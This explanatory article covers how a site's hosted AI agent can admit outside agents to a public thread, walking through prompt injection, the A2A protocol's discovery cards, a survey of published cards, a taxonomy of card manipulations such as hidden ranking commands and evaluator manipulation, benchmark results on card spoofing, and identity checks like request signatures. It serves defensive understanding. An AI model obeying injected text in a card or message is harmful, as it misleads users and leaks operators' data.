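# How outside AI agents are admitted to a public conversation with a hosted agent, and the security risks

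## What it means for an outside AI agent to join a public conversation

Some websites run an AI agent that answers questions in a thread anyone can read. A smaller number also let strangers' AI agents ask the site's agent questions while people and other agents read along. For example, a software project might want its users' coding agents to ask its help agent about a bug, and might leave the answer public for the next person with the same bug. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents from many owners talk to each other while people watch.

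The *hosted agent* is the agent that the site runs and outsiders may address. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and sets the rules of the conversation. An *external agent* is run by someone else and asks to talk to the hosted agent. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The operator often knows nothing about an external agent beyond what arrives over the network. The hosted agent still has to read the external agent's text and respond to it, and with current language models, even reading a stranger's text is a risk.

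### Why a message can steer the agent that receives it

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Such a system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, the model can't open a file or send an email, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next.

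The rest of the agent makes up for this. *Tools* are functions, such as searching a database or sending an email, that ordinary software runs when the model's output contains a correctly formatted request. *Memory* is stored text that the software adds to the model's later inputs. This software, called the *harness*, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and feeds their results back to the model, often many times before the agent gives a single answer.

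On each call, the model can read only what is in its *context window*, the limited span of text it can process at once. For a hosted agent in a public thread, the window typically holds the operator's standing instructions, a description of the tools, some of the thread, notes from memory and the newest message. The harness joins these into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model computes what comes next from the whole sequence.

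Markers in the sequence show where the operator's instructions end and a visitor's message begins, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority. A trained model strongly tends to do so but is not guaranteed to. With a database, a programmer can send a command and a user's data separately, and the database will not execute the data, whatever the user typed. A language model has no such separation because it processes instructions and data in the same computation, and it cannot answer a message without the message affecting that computation.

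*Prompt injection* exploits this with text that a language model receives as data but treats as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a direct form, in which a user types the hostile text into the system, from an indirect form, in which the system retrieves it from a web page, document or tool result. In its example of the indirect form, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that cause the recipient's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

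An external agent addresses its message directly to the hosted agent, but the message may contain hostile text that the external agent picked up earlier from a web page and passed on without its principal's knowledge. So even reliably knowing who runs an external agent would not establish whether its messages are safe.

Visitors come to a hosted agent to ask for things, and a request is a kind of instruction. The agent therefore can't treat their messages only as material to summarise, as an email assistant could, in principle, treat incoming email. The operator wants the agent to grant some requests from strangers and refuse others, but the difference lies in what the text means, and that is hard to check with software.

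A successful injection can also outlast the conversation. If the harness stores the hostile text in memory, that text can reappear in later conversations with other people. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such text can spread from one agent to the next.

### A library's agent and three things an attacker may want from it

In a hypothetical example, a town library runs an agent that answers questions in a public thread on its website. The agent can search the catalogue and email the staff. The library admits outside agents to the thread so that residents' AI assistants can ask about books and opening hours.

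An attacker may want this agent to *act*. Its only tool that affects anything outside the thread is the staff email, and an attacker who took control of it could send the librarians a false notice from a sender they trust, or several thousand notices. The damage from such an attack depends mostly on the agent's tools. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent with narrow permissions could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

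Another attacker may want the agent to *disclose* something, such as its standing instructions, the staff addresses, or a resident's confidential question that is still in its memory. Security practitioners use the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together put private data at high risk: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three at once. A hosted agent in a public thread has the last two by design, because it takes in strangers' messages and publishes its replies. An attacker who gets a secret into a reply can read it on the page, without needing a hidden channel. Access to private data is the only one of the three that the library can remove without closing the thread to outsiders.

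Someone may also want to shape what the agent *says* to readers. The library's agent might announce a false closing date, recommend a particular shop or appear to take a side in a local election, all in the library's name. The agent needs no tools or secrets to do this, so an operator who removed both would still face the risk. This harms readers, who may not realise that a stranger steered the answer. A confident false claim or a series of leading questions may be enough, even without an injection. The Frontier Model Forum puts misdirected actions and access to private data first among its concerns, which suits an agent that works in private for one user. A public thread adds an audience, and I expect...

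attackers to make use of it.

### One message from arrival to removal

Suppose a woman who runs a reading group asks her assistant agent to find out whether the library can lend her eight copies of a novel in March. Her agent first reads the library's *discovery card*, a machine-readable file that lists an agent's name, skills, address for messages and login requirements. The library may ask for the visiting agent's card in return.

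Next, the library's server checks the external agent's identity by verifying a credential the agent presents, perhaps a cryptographic key tied to the reading group's web domain. A valid key shows only that the message came from someone who holds the key, not what that person intends. Software or a member of staff then carries out the *admission review*, deciding whether the agent may take part and on what terms. The library might let a newcomer ask about the catalogue but hold any request that would trigger an email until a librarian has looked at it.

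The server then checks the message against the agent's *rate limit*, a cap on how many messages or how much computation one participant may use in a given time. This check comes after identification because the cap must be tied to an identity. Otherwise, one person could run fifty agents and collect fifty allowances, which is a *Sybil attack*. Counting messages also takes very little computation, so the server does it before the next step, which may involve a call to a language model.

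In that step, called *quarantine*, the library keeps the untrusted text away from the hosted agent's tools, private data and standing instructions while processing it. For example, a separate model without tools could extract the title, the number of copies and the month, and the harness could pass only those three details to the hosted agent. The hosted agent then searches the catalogue, finds five copies, emails the staff about the other three and writes a reply.

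Publication is a separate step because the operator can hold the reply back until then. Once the reply is published, people read it, and any agent that follows the thread may take both the question and the reply into its context window. If the question turns out to contain an injection, the library can take the post down and suspend the agent that sent it. Taking the post down does not delete copies that others have made, or erase it from the memory of an agent that has already processed it.

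A hostile message can pass many of these checks without anyone lying. If the reading group's agent had picked up an injection from a web page, it would still have a truthful card, a valid key, a clean record and a modest number of messages. Only the quarantine, or a librarian who looked at the email or the reply before it went out, would probably catch the problem.

### The protocols, and what A2A leaves to the operator

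Agents from different makers need a common format for these exchanges. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard by which one agent finds, calls and exchanges messages with another. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, then donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation launched A2A as one of its projects on 23 June (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM's competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), was about a month older. In *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) announced on 29 August that the IBM team would wind down development of ACP and bring its technology into A2A.

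Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) dates the specification freeze to 12 March, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) also give March. Other dates in circulation may come from software that developers built on the draft. For example, Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 released* lists a Java toolkit that already followed the version 1.0 draft in January.

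News came on 17 August 2026 that A2A was moving again, this time into the Agentic AI Foundation, which Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes as the Linux Foundation's body for agentic AI. By then A2A had wide corporate backing. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports over 150 supporters, though that count doesn't measure how many agents use the protocol with strangers.

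Two other protocols are often mentioned alongside A2A. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data rather than to another agent. In an example from *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026), a restaurant manager's agent uses MCP to read the inventory and A2A to deal with the suppliers' agents. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, is for agents that meet on the open internet without a shared platform. Each agent proves its identity with a decentralised identifier, an identity record that its owner publishes.

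Google designed A2A for delegating work. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a client agent that formulates a task and a remote agent that carries it out, with communication "oriented towards task completion". Its example is a hiring manager whose agent gets other agents to find candidates for a job. The deployments that the Agentic AI Foundation lists also delegate work. For example, Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to hand long-running jobs to agents inside apps.

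The basic unit in A2A is a task, which moves through fixed states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Ghumare explains that a task accepts no further messages once it reaches one of its four final states, so a conversation that continues becomes a series of tasks under a shared context identifier. A2A's designers also assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque, so each side can work without access to the other's model, tools, memory or plans. This suits two companies that want to keep their systems private, but it also means that the library can't use the protocol to inspect a visiting agent's internals.

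The library could still run its thread over A2A. Each question would be a message, and the protocol has a "rejected" state for a task that an agent declines. But the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves each agent to define who may do what, and it recommends rate limits but does not require them. It also says that when a client asks for a list of tasks, the server must return only those the client has permission to see. That suits a business with confidential jobs, but in the library's thread everyone reads everyone's questions. The library therefore has to decide for itself what to publish, how to label each speaker, whose turn it is and when to take a post down. Each A2A message has one of two roles, "user" or "agent", which is enough for a client and a server but does not tell a dozen visitors apart.

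The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires implementations to sanitise content from users to prevent injection attacks. Web developers have known for years how to do this for content sent to a database, but no known procedure removes every malicious instruction from content sent to a language model while leaving every legitimate request intact.

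## How discovery cards work and how they can mislead

Before the reading group's agent can ask about the novel, it has to find the library's agent and learn how to address it. In A2A, it gets this information from the library's discovery card, called an Agent Card. The card is a JSON file, a text format that pairs labels with values, so ordinary software can read it without a language model. But several of the values are sentences meant for a language model, and whoever publishes the card can write anything there. Reading a stranger's card therefore exposes an agent to the stranger's text before the two exchange any messages.

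### How an agent finds and fetches a card

The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, an early copy of the official guide, describes three ways to find a card. An agent that has the other agent's domain can look at a fixed path there. Without a domain, it can search for the kind of help it needs in a registry, a catalogue where owners list their agents' cards. A developer can also write the card, or its address, into the agent's settings. The guide does not standardize registry search, so only the fixed path works the same way everywhere.

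That path is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's domain. "Well-known" paths are an internet convention for files that software should be able to find without first looking up their location. The file was called `agent.json` until 30 July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so anyone who follows an older guide may look in the wrong place.

Suppose a resident's agent knows the library's domain. It requests the card, and the library's server returns it. The agent's software picks the first address listed on the card whose connection method it supports, then checks how the library wants visitors to log in. It gets the credential separately, for example from a login service, and attaches it to every message it sends.

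An agent choosing between several providers has to compare their cards. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how the software puts the free text of each card into the model's context window, and the model decides which provider to call. No person checks the cards first, so a well-placed sentence in a card can affect the choice before the agent behind it has done anything.

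Cards change rarely, so the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that agents keep a copy. The library's server can attach an expiry time and a tag that changes when the card does. Once the copy expires, the visiting agent checks whether the tag has changed and downloads the card again only if it has. This saves traffic, but if an intruder replaces the library's card, some visitors may keep using the intruder's version for a while after the library restores its own.

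A card can also declare that a fuller version, the extended card, is available after login. The visitor logs in by one of the methods listed in the public card, requests the extended card and uses it in place of the public one for the rest of the session. The server may give different visitors different versions of the extended card. For example, the library could advertise catalogue searches to everyone but show a skill for booking its meeting room only to registered local groups. A newer copy of the discovery guide, *agent discovery*, recommends the extended card for sensitive details. An agent may therefore offer more than its public card lists.

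### What the card contains

Version 1.0 of the specification defines 14 card fields, eight of which are required. The table gives their values for the library's agent. The last column shows which fields contain natural language that a model will read, following Guirao Aguilera and colleagues.

| Field | Required | The library's entry | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Town Library Help Agent | Yes |
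| `description` | Yes | Answers questions about books and opening hours in a public thread | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | The address for messages, the connection method and the A2A version | No |
| `version` | Yes | 1.0.0 | No |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Extended card available; no live streaming of replies | No |
| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | Plain text | No |
| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Plain text | No |
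| `skills` | Yes | Catalogue search: finds titles and counts available copies. Example: "Do you have eight copies of this novel?" | Yes |
| `provider` | No | Town Library, with the address of its website | Yes |
| `documentationUrl` | No | The address of a page with the thread's rules | No |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Login through an outside identity service | No |
| `securityRequirements` | No | Visitors must use that login | No |
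| `signatures` | No | None yet | No |
| `iconUrl` | No | The address of the library's logo | No |

The `skills` field has the most room for prose. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and a set of keywords, and can also include example requests that the agent handles. These examples look like instructions, so a hostile instruction among them might not stand out.

The table slightly understates how much free text a card can hold. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also allows a description for each login method and for each optional feature listed under `capabilities`. These descriptions would reach a model if the software pasted in the whole file, but not if it passed on only the four marked fields.

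Shortening a discovery card doesn't necessarily make it safer. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed format that contains only the name, description, addresses, version and skills. This format keeps most of the prose but drops the login requirements and the input and output formats, which ordinary software can check.

A publisher can sign the card in the optional `signatures` field so that others can check where it came from, but a signed card can still contain false claims.

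### The card has no standard place for house rules

A visitor ought to know the library's rules before posting. The library might allow ten questions a day, forbid advertising and have a librarian review any request that would trigger an email. None of the discovery card's 14 fields, or the smaller fields inside them, is meant for rate limits, rules of conduct or terms of review.

The library can put its rules on a web page and link to it from `documentationUrl`, as in the table, but a visiting agent doesn't have to open the link. The library can also write the rules into the description, which the visitor's model will probably read. This is awkward because it puts instructions in text that another agent receives as data. A cautious visitor's filter might reject the card for that reason, even though the instructions are legitimate.

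A2A addresses this with *extensions*, additions to the protocol that anyone can define and identify with a unique address. The library could declare a house-rules extension under `capabilities` in its card and give the daily limit as a machine-readable value. If the extension is marked as required, the server must return an error to any client that does not declare support for it.

But unless many other sites adopted the same extension, few visitors would have software that supports it, and requiring it would shut most of them out. A visitor can also declare support in its request and then ignore the rules, so the library has to enforce its limits on its own server whatever the card contains. Without an extension, a visitor may discover the daily limit only by exceeding it. The server then returns an error and can suggest how long to wait.

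### A visitor does not need a card

In A2A, the client sends requests and the server answers them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every server to make a card available but does not require clients to do so. The request that delivers a message also has no field for a card. It consists of the message, some delivery settings, an optional routing label and a general-purpose space for extra data.

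So the library must publish a card, while the reading group's agent can post a question without one. The library could still make its own rule that visitors must have a card. Visitors might give the card's address on a registration form or in the space for extra data. This rule would turn away agents that only make requests and so have had no reason to publish a card.

This limits how much card attacks matter to a host. A hostile card can reach the library's agent only if the library reads visitors' cards or its agent calls other agents. The agent might call another library's lending agent to pass on a request, or call a visitor back with a late answer. A2A also lets the server send late answers without a card, by posting updates to a web address the visitor supplies.

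A library that does neither must still protect its own card, because visitors rely on it. An intruder who replaced the card could send residents' agents to a different server, which the agents would treat as the library. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this more serious than a hostile card on a domain the attacker registered, because lists of approved organisations and earlier vetting would not stop such a takeover.

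If the library asks for visitors' cards, it can avoid much of the risk by not showing them to a model. Ordinary software can take the address and login details from a card and store the prose for a librarian to read. The software still has to check the address before using it, since a hostile card could point to a machine inside the library's network.

### What a survey of public cards found

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also looked for cards on the open internet. They requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After they discarded error pages, unrelated files and anything without the eight required fields, 310 valid cards remained, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

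The true number of A2A agents is probably larger, because the search would have missed cards that owners publish only in a registry, share privately or keep behind a login. It may also have missed cards on subdomains, where the specification's sample agent has its address. But an operator who opened a thread in early 2026 and admitted only agents with a valid public card would have had few to choose from.

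Many published cards are faulty. Lane (2026) reached the conclusion in his title, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, while adding a section for cards to APIs.io, a directory of software interfaces. Only ten of the 65 cards counted in a report from his company, API Evangelist, were readable. An operator who reads visitors' cards with strict software would turn away honest visitors whose cards are badly made, but lenient software would accept odd files that a checker may not be able to interpret.

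Two people then independently read all 310 valid cards and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300, or 96.8%. Because most cards were benign, the readers could often have agreed by chance, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. It was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the two readers settled them by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

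The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description read like ordinary marketing, with a precise accuracy figure and a claim to support more protocols than its competitors. A sentence in the middle stated, in effect, that this agent should come first whenever someone recommends tools of its kind. A model choosing a provider might treat that sentence as a rule, although a person would take it for boasting.

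"Malicious" is a strong word for a pushy advertisement, and nothing in the survey shows that the card diverted any work or that the agent behind it did harm. The two readers judged the text of the cards without testing the agents, so any of the 282 benign cards could belong to an agent that behaves badly, and some of the 27 suspicious ones may come from honest companies that wrote overly promotional descriptions.

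The survey shows that hostile cards were rare in the spring of 2026, at least where the researchers looked. I don't find this very reassuring, because so few cards were in public use that an attacker had little to gain from writing a hostile one.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

The same researchers list ten kinds of card manipulation and sort them into three groups by the attacker's main aim. One card can combine several kinds. They based the list partly on the survey and partly on earlier research into prompt injection. The survey found only one card that both readers called malicious, so the list mainly describes what attackers could do.

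Some cards try to influence which agent the reading agent chooses. *Indirect injection* puts explicit commands in the card to override the reading agent's reasoning. *Ranking manipulation* relies on superlatives, unsupported performance figures or comparisons with rivals, as the cryptocurrency card did. *Evaluator manipulation* asks a model that screens cards for safety to judge the card safe.

Ranking manipulation mainly threatens agents that are choosing a provider, which the library's agent normally isn't doing. Evaluator manipulation could affect the library more directly. If the library uses a model to screen visitors' cards, attackers could target that model even if the hosted agent never sees a card.

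A discovery card can misrepresent what an agent does. In *skill deception*, the card exaggerates the agent's skills or describes them differently from what the agent really does. *Skill chaining* presents skills that look harmless one at a time but are dangerous together, such as one that reads a contact list and another that sends messages. *Out-of-context skills* do not fit the agent's stated purpose, as when a weather assistant offers cryptocurrency transactions.

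A careful reader can notice when a card describes a weather assistant that handles money. Skill deception is harder to detect because a false card can be internally consistent. The agent's behaviour may be the only evidence of skill deception or of capability cloaking, in which an agent runs hidden functions behind a harmless card.

A misleading card can get past checks in several ways. *Unicode tricks* use look-alike or invisible characters to disguise text from a filter while leaving it readable to a model. *Context pollution* buries a hostile instruction in a large amount of harmless text. A *URL pivot* uses a deceptive domain or a redirect to send the caller away from the apparent provider. *Metadata gaps* are missing, contradictory or malformed entries that stop a check from working properly.

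Gaps in a card's metadata are hard to act on because honest publishers leave them too. If Lane is right about the state of published cards, a checker that treated every gap as an attack would reject a large share of harmless agents.

Like A2A, the Model Context Protocol gives models descriptions written by outsiders, in this case of tools, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues expect eight of the ten manipulations to carry over directly. They also built a validator, SECCARD, to look for all ten. Their tests measured how well it detected manipulated cards, but not whether those cards would have fooled a working agent.

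### Do the attacks work?

SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company Trustwave, demonstrated that an agent could win tasks from a coordinating agent by exaggerating its abilities in its card. Keysight, which makes test equipment, demonstrated that hostile text in a card can steer the agent that reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar in which manipulated cards sent coordinating agents to an attacker's server. All three attacks worked on agents that read other agents' cards, so a library that reads none would not be exposed in the same way.

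A demonstration doesn't tell us how often an attack succeeds. For that, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, built a benchmark, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It covers six attacks on systems that use A2A:

- *card spoofing*, in which an attacker publishes forged copies of a genuine card;
- *capability cloaking*;
- *cycle overflow*, in which a request sends agents round in circles;
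- *half-open task flooding*, in which an attacker starts many tasks and leaves them waiting for input;
- *agent-side request forgery*, in which an agent fetches an internal address on the attacker's behalf;
- *artifact-triggered script injection*, in which an agent returns a result containing a script that can run in the user's browser.

The researchers tested a whole system built from the A2A project's sample code. A coordinating agent takes a user's request and passes work to three remote agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing its instructions, tools and cards. They then had a language model write the test cases from descriptions of each attack and setting.

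The benchmark has 1,800 cases. Each of the three settings has 100 harmless tasks and 100 cases of every attack except capability cloaking, which the researchers measured by its effect on the harmless tasks. The benchmark also uses the harmless tasks to measure usefulness, since a system that refused every request would resist every attack.

### One genuine card among ten forgeries

To test card spoofing, a language model wrote a realistic card, such as one for a travel planner or a tax adviser. It then made near-copies with one small change each, such as a letter from another alphabet in the name, a different version number or a different web address. The model under test saw the genuine card among ten forgeries and had to pick one agent for a task. The attack succeeded if the model did not pick the genuine card.

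Li and colleagues ran the test on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. On average, the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. Grok 4 was the most resistant but still failed in some cases. All five models are well behind the newest ones, and the result may not hold for their successors.

The success rate of 0.82 partly reflects how hard the test was. A model choosing at random among eleven cards would miss the genuine one ten times out of eleven, a rate of about 0.91. The tested models found it in about 18% of cases, roughly twice as often as chance, which suggests they had only a slight ability to recognize it.

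An appendix to the paper varies the number of forgeries. With *k* forgeries and one genuine card, a blind choice fails with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which gives the last column below.

| Forgeries | Reported success of the attack | Success against a blind choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |

The researchers describe this as a steep rise in vulnerability, but most of the rise would occur even if the model chose blindly. They also don't explain why the figure of 99% for ten forgeries differs from the average of 0.82 in the main results. The printed instructions offer the model ten cards, not eleven, and describe nine kinds of forgery. This hardly changes the comparison, because a blind choice would still fail 90% of the time with nine forgeries.

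The forgeries limit what the result can show. If two cards differ only in their version numbers, 1.0.0 and 1.0.1, no reader could tell from the text which is genuine. The researchers also wrote stricter instructions that told the model to check signatures and prefer trusted registries. But the card template had no signature field, and a model can't verify a registry by reading a card.

Most of the forgeries would not have diverted a task. Each kind changed a single field, and only one of the nine kinds changed the agent's web address. A model that picked a card with an altered letter in the name would still have sent its task to the genuine agent. A real attacker would change the address as well, so the test measures whether a model notices a forgery, not how often an attacker would receive the task.

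I think the result suggests that a model can't establish who published a card from the card's text. This matters most where an agent chooses from a list that strangers can add to. If a resident's agent searches an open registry for the town library, it may find several convincing copies of the library's card. If the agent already knows the library's domain, it can fetch the card from there. An attacker would then have to take over the library's site or divert the connection to substitute a forgery.

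## Establishing who is behind an agent

A forged card can match the library's real one almost word for word, so a visiting agent needs evidence beyond the card's text to tell which is real. The library also needs evidence about its visitors. Asking who is behind an agent can mean asking any of four things: who published the card, who sent the request, whom the sender is acting for, and whether two participants are the same one.

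The party that published an agent's card, the party sending its requests and the person it acts for can all be different. Suppose a resident who wants a book uses an assistant run by a large company. The company published the assistant's card, but the request may come from one of the company's servers or from someone who stole that server's credentials. The resident may also have another assistant in the thread under a different name, and no check on the company's card or server would reveal this.

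### Who published a card

Card signatures rely on a pair of keys. The library keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software computes a signature from the card and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, while JSON allows many ways to write the same content. These two lines, shortened from the library's card, mean the same thing:

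```
{ "version": "1.0.0", "name": "Town Library Help Agent" }
{"name":"Town Library Help Agent","version":"1.0.0"}
```

A2A therefore has both sides convert the card to a *canonical form*, like the lower line, before they sign or check it. The conversion sorts the labels, removes the spaces between items and allows only one way to write each number. According to the documentation of Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a toolkit that signs cards, programs in Rust and Python would otherwise order the labels differently and reject each other's signatures. The signer also leaves out the `signatures` field and optional fields that hold only default values. If the visitor's software keeps one of those fields, a genuine card fails the check.

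The library adds the signature and a short header to the card. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, the manual for an open-source agent framework, the header contains the key's identifier, the signing algorithm and, optionally, a web address where visitors can fetch the public key. The visitor's software rebuilds the card's canonical form, finds the key and checks the signature, and the check fails if even one letter of the card has changed.

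The key's address can't be trusted on its own, because whoever signs the card also writes the header that contains the address. A forger can sign a fake card for the library with a new key and link to that key, and the signature will verify. The visitor has to get the library's key from a source it already trusts, such as the library's domain or an earlier visit. It can then pick the genuine card out of a registry full of copies, which the models in Li and colleagues' test could rarely do from the text. A signature also protects a card that the visitor saved months ago, after the secure connection that delivered it has closed. It helps less against an intruder who controls the library's website if visitors fetch the key from that site.

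When the library replaces its key, it can sign the card with both the old and new keys for a while. AG2 accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so visitors who know either key can still verify the card. But a thief with the old key can fool any visitor who still trusts it.

A2A leaves it to the visitor to decide whom to trust. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, says the visitor must decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do about a revoked key. It also reports that the specification advises clients to check signatures when a card has them. A client that did only this would accept a forged card with the signature removed. AG2 prevents this by rejecting every unsigned card once a developer turns checking on, but a client with checking on could not use the library's current card, which is unsigned.

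A valid signature does not prove that the card's claims are true. According to Ghumare, signing protects a card's integrity, but whether to give work to the organisation behind the key is a separate decision.

### Who sent a request

A visitor can post without a card, so evidence about the request is usually more useful to the library than a card. In A2A, a visitor sends its credential in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that accompany a web request, according to *A2A security*, a guide from Tyk, which makes API management software.

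The credential may be an *access token*, a string that a login service issues. The library checks that a trusted service issued the token and that it has not expired. Most access tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one from a log can post as its owner until it expires. *A2A Protocol*, a technical summary of version 1.0, lists the lack of a section on replay (the reuse of a captured request) as one of the specification's gaps.

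*Mutual TLS* makes copying harder. TLS is the encryption behind `https`, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the visitor also presents a certificate and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key, so a captured request can't be reused on another connection. But many sites receive their traffic through an outside company's server, and the visitor proves its identity only to that server. If the library did this, it would have to rely on the company to report who connected.

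A *signed request* carries its proof with it through such servers. An IETF project called Web Bot Auth is writing a standard for this (the IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops many of the internet's technical standards). Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the main proposal. For the reading group's agent, it would work like this:

1. The group publishes its public key in a file at a fixed path on its own domain.
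2. The agent signs each request and adds three headers: the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the key file.
3. The library's server fetches the key file, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the library uses the file's address as the visitor's identifier, which it can log, limit or block.

The address is only a claim until the server has fetched the file. Fetching it carries the same risk as following an address on a stranger's card, so Meunier and Major advise servers to refuse addresses inside private networks and to limit the file's size and how long they wait for it.

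The minimum signature the draft requires is too weak for a public thread. It has to cover only the library's domain name and the address of the key file, not the body of the request, which contains the visitor's question. Someone who captured one request could therefore send a different question with the same signature until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The library should ask visitors to also sign a digest of the body, a short value that changes if the text changes. It can also ask for a new number with each request and reject repeats.

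Theft of the private key is harder to deal with. The group can delete the public key from its file, but a server with a saved copy will accept the stolen key until the copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The proposal offers no way to warn those servers sooner.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It is not evidence of who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A related draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, would let signers publish their identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, but these too would be the signer's own statements.

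Web Bot Auth is running late. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter, approved in October 2025, set April 2026 as the date for submitting a finished standard for review. The group adopted Meunier and Major's text as its working draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Patton (2025) wrote that he and his colleague Jonathan Hoyland feared signed requests might not be secure enough for this use, and proposed binding each signature to the TLS connection.

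The charter also excludes interfaces between agents. It covers agents that visit websites made for people, so the library's public web page is in scope but its A2A address is not. The library could still check the same signatures at that address, but it can't assume that A2A visitors will send them. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload HTTP-Sig* (2026) is a separate draft for signed requests between services. Each service needs an identity token, so the library and a stranger's agent would first need a token issuer they both accept.

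### A room that lists its agents' keys

An operator who expects only a few known agents can keep a list of their keys. The documentation for Kibitz, a system for online rooms that people and agents share, describes such a design. Each agent holds a private key, and the room's operator puts the matching public key in the room's manifest, a signed list that can also give each agent a display name and permissions.

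To enter, the agent signs a statement that names the room and the certificate of its current connection. The admission software checks the statement against the manifest before adding the agent to the list of participants. Someone who copies the statement can't use it in another room or on another connection. The agent keeps signing new statements while it stays. To expel an agent, the operator removes its key.

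The key check proves that a holder of a listed key is connected now. The operator has to learn whose key it is outside the system, perhaps from a stranger's email, and the proof is only as reliable as that step. One person could also submit two keys. For an open thread, the larger difficulty is that someone has to add each newcomer to the list. Kibitz also lets an operator accept any agent that a chosen issuer vouches for, which moves the work of checking to the issuer.

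### On whose behalf an agent acts

A signed request often identifies the company that runs an assistant but not the person using it. Meunier and Major propose that the provider of an automated client own the signing key, and their protocol does not authenticate users. If thousands of residents use one company's assistant, all their questions may arrive under one identifier. The library could not then suspend one rude user without suspending the rest, unless the company sent a separate label for each person.

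Extra signatures don't establish who an agent is acting for. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature and sends the request to a website. The website can confirm that both took part, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to other standards.

The usual way to identify a principal is through an account. A person or company registers with a service that checks identity documents or a business register. The account holder then approves an agent, and the service issues the agent a token linked to the account. The library may never see the account holder's name, but it can report abuse to the service, which knows whom to contact.

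A link between an agent and a verified account shows that someone in control of the account approved the agent at some point. The account may be stolen or rented, and its holder may know nothing about a particular message the agent sends. A hijacked agent would still carry its principal's approval.

For an important action, the library can ask for fresh approval. Ghumare describes an A2A state in which a task pauses until the client supplies a credential or a person's consent. The credential should arrive over a separate channel, because any agent that relays it could read it. Approval for one step doesn't cover later messages in the same task. If the woman agrees to borrow eight novels, her agent can't use that consent to book the meeting room.

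### Why free accounts defeat rules about accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. If accounts are free, this can defeat any rule that counts accounts. For example, if three complaints hide a post, one person with three accounts can hide any post. A suspended participant can also return under a new name within minutes, and twenty agents that seem interested in the same question may all be run by one person.

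Keys don't stop one operator from posing as many visitors, since anyone can generate a thousand of them for free. Domains cost a little, but their owners can create free subdomains, and under Web Bot Auth each subdomain can have its own key file and therefore its own identifier. Meunier and Major accept that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The library could count all the subdomains of a domain as one visitor, but some hosting companies give every customer a subdomain of the same domain, so this rule would count thousands of unrelated customers as one visitor.

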